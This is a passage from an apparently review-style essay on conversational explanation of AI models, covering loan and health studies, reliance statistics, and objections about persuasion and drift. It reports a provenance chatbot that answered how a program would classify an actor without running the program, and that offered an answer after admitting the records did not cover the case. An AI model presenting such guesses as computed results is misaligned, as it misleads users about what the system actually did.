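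Zhang and colleagues also chose photographs for which the better classifier had the more sensible map. Someone who learned to prefer maps that covered several parts of an animal and little of the background would usually pick the better classifier. The extra trust was reasonable for these maps, but the experiment can't show whether misleading maps would have increased trust too.

*Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* reports an experiment in which more than 60 people used software that explained a credit-approval model and a heart-disease model. One version presented a large amount of fixed information. A second organised the material around "how" and "why" questions, and a third covered more kinds of question and let people type their own. The researchers found that people used the explanations more effectively as the software answered more questions.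 Some of the improvement may be due to better organisation, since the interactive versions also reorganised the information.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversation on a task much like the loan officer's. The 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation. The other four groups could also use five explanation tools, including SHAP, a what-if tool and one that showed the smallest change that would reverse the prediction.

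These four groups used the tools through different interfaces. One had a dashboard, and another had a chat in which people chose questions from buttons. A third had a similar chat that steered them towards the facts they had considered important, an idea taken from Miller's evaluative AI. The last could type anything to a chatbot powered by GPT-4.

According to the paper's abstract, conversation improved understanding, but people who used the button chats did not score significantly higher than dashboard users on any measure of understanding. On the objective measure, the GPT-4 group scored significantly lower than the other three groups that received explanations. That measure compared the three facts people said had influenced their own decision with the facts SHAP ranked highest, so a person who sensibly rejected the model's reasoning would also score badly.

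Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the chats. People who used the dashboard or a button chat found the model more understandable and predictable than did people who saw only its recommendations.

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* describes an earlier study in which 30 health professionals used a system that combined a parser like TalkToModel's with a general language model and supported its explanations with scientific evidence. They reported understanding the model's assessments more clearly, and the evidence helped them judge how far to trust the model. Such self-reports are useful to a designer, but they can differ widely from performance. Before any conversation, participants in Zhang's Grad-CAM study already chose the right classifier 82% of the time, yet rated their understanding at only about 4 out of 7.

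### Delivering an explanation or changing it

Some systems use conversation to deliver an explanation that another program has already finished. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a language model takes the last step, putting an explanation into words for people without technical training. In other systems, what the person says affects what the software explains.

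Mathur and Desai argue that most research on conversational explanation still treats conversation as a way to deliver explanations. In one of their invented scenarios, a 72-year-old woman asks a health app why it raised a concern. The app replies with her average blood pressure, a score for how regularly she takes her medicine and how often she reported fatigue. She reads the reply twice but never mentions it to her doctor. The information was right, and delivering it in plainer language and smaller pieces might have been enough to help her.

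In the second scenario, a student gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and a tutoring program gives her the same explanation each time. She is confused about which term to isolate first, and the explanation doesn't address that. To help her, the program would have to find out what she had misunderstood and explain that, rather than repeat the same explanation in a friendlier tone.

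The difference also matters at the bank. Suppose the applicant reads that her debt is too high and replies that she has hardly any. A system that only delivers explanations can define "debt" for her again, but one with access to the data could look up where the figure came from and find that a credit agency still lists a car loan she has repaid. What needs explaining is then an error in her record rather than the model's refusal, and knowing about that error is more useful to her than an explanation of the model.

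*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* describes a prototype that lets a user start with a program's result and go on to question the data behind it. The program learns to describe a category, such as Oscar-winning actors, from examples of actors who belong to it and actors who don't. A chatbot receives this description along with its provenance, the record of where the data came from and how the system extracted the examples.

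The researchers tested the prototype with a language model that played six kinds of user, such as an AI engineer and a data sceptic. Each conversation had a limit of three turns, and another language model marked the conversations out of 5. Average marks ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. This is an easy way to find obvious faults, but no human users took part, so the marks don't show that anyone would understand the program better.

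TalkToModel also lets users change what it explains, because it runs a new computation for whichever group or change they ask about. But its designers chose the available operations in advance, so it cannot answer questions that require any others.

An auditor can check every version of an explanation against the same finished chart if the system only uses conversation to present that chart, but has to check each answer separately if the conversation can change what the system explains.

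### A fluent partner may persuade

One objection to conversational explanation is that it may make a model more convincing without helping people understand it better. Results on reliance from He and colleagues support this objection. The fourth and fifth columns of the table cover cases in which a person's first answer differed from the model's.

| What people had | Correct overall | Agreed with the model | Switched when the model was right | Kept their answer when the model was wrong | Minutes |
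|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Chat that steered people | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

All four groups with explanations were significantly more likely than the first group to abandon a correct answer when the model was wrong. The GPT-4 group was also significantly more likely to do this than the dashboard group. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, and every group scored below the 70% that people would have got by accepting every recommendation. The averages imply that about four in five of the recommendations the GPT-4 group rejected were correct, so people had not learned from an hour of conversation when to disagree with the model.

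Most of the increase in agreement came with the explanation tools themselves. Agreement was 12 percentage points higher with the dashboard than with recommendations alone, and only another 3 points higher with GPT-4. He and colleagues suspect that both the dashboard and the conversational interface make people overestimate how well they understand the model, and that fluent conversation makes this worse. They added the GPT-4 group after registering their plans for the experiment, so its results need confirmation.

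Fluent text can raise confidence even without a conversation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a language model would answer follow-up questions, before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The model was explaining its own answers, but a fluent explanation from a separate system could have the same effect.

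One reply is that designers can make a system question people instead of reassuring them. Fichtel and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which people reasoned better when an AI system framed its explanations as questions. A bank's chatbot could ask the loan officer what would make a refusal wrong before showing her the reasons for it. However, the steering chat in He's study also tried to make people examine their own reasons, and it did not significantly improve reliance compared with the ordinary chat.

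Another reply is that the trust may be deserved. Zhang's participants trusted the maps more and also used them better. The objection applies when trust rises but performance doesn't, so a trial has to measure both and include cases in which the model is wrong. If participants only rated how likeable or responsive a chatbot was, a persuasive chatbot would score well even if it didn't improve their performance.

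### Answers that drift from the model

A second objection is that an explainer who adapts an answer to the listener may stop describing what the model computed. Mathur and Desai's traveller could not tell whether his earlier remarks had affected a recommendation or had only made the explanation for it sound plausible. A chatbot that remembers the conversation can draw on many such remarks to make its explanations plausible.

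A sample conversation with the provenance prototype shows how this can happen. A simulated user asked how the program would treat an actor who had been nominated for an Oscar but had not won. The chatbot said the program would exclude the actor, and cited Keanu Reeves and Harrison Ford as examples of actors who had not won. This was a reasonable guess from the records, but the chatbot had not run the program on such an actor. When the user asked about an actor with an Oscar for something other than acting, the chatbot said the records did not cover the case, then suggested an answer anyway. TalkToModel would answer a similar question about a patient by changing the patient's data and running the model.

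Lakkaraju and colleagues had foreseen the choice between free-form and scripted answers. Free-form answers can be wrong or lose the context, while scripted ones are reliable but take a lot of work to write and may not suit the conversation. TalkToModel uses scripts for their reliability. A compromise is to let a language model choose the words while the figures come from a computation that the user can inspect.

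*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tests a version of this idea with a chatbot that makes statements about data. Some participants saw citations linking the statements to the analysis behind them, some saw the program code, and others saw neither. Average ratings of the statements' accuracy were 2.55 with citations, 2.44 with code and 0.93 with neither. Participants who saw citations also reported a better understanding of the system than either of the other groups did.

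These ratings show that people like having a source, but not that citations protect them from false statements, because a citation can make even a false statement look more accurate. To test whether citations protect people, researchers would have to attach them to some statements that the analysis doesn't support and see whether people notice.

If the SHAP values misdescribe the model, a chatbot that reports them exactly will still pass the error on to the user.

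### Whether software can be a partner

A third objection is that software can't take part in a joint activity if it can't keep track of what both parties understand. Fisher (2025), in *Adaptive Explanations*, points out that two people can know the same thing without having common ground. An applicant and a chatbot may both have the information that car loans count as debt, without either having any indication that the other has it. On this view, a person who uses TalkToModel is consulting a good reference work rather than taking part in a joint activity.

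Defenders of these systems can reply that people often only need to look something up. The health workers in the TalkToModel study found facts faster and more accurately with a system that had no estimate of their knowledge. The system did keep track of which group was under discussion and repeated it in each answer, so a phrase like "these people" referred to the same group for the user and the system. This may be enough for looking up a figure, by Clark's standard of understanding well enough for current purposes.

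This weakness is clearer in more demanding explanations. Fichtel and colleagues examined nine conversations closely and found that participants often had to make an extra effort before the language model could detect what they understood. They also describe a 2024 study by Klowait and colleagues, in which a chatbot based on GPT-4 showed signs of co-construction only when people actively treated it as a partner. The person then does much of the monitoring that the explainer is supposed to do. This may be manageable for a confident user, but probably not for an applicant who doesn't know what she has misunderstood.

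In a typed conversation, the software also cannot see cues such as a frown. Software that could see and hear might do better, provided it changed its explanation in response to what it detected.

Researchers can study that response without deciding whether software understands anyone. In one of Fisher's studies of people explaining games, explainees participated actively, as they normally would. In another, they were trained to give only neutral responses such as "mm-hm", and in a third, to contribute their own ideas. Fisher could then see how the explainers' behaviour changed. A bank could test a chatbot the same way by having some trained applicants reply only "ok" and others make a specific mistake about their car loan. If both groups received the same explanation, the chatbot would not be adapting to what they understood, even if it seemed attentive.
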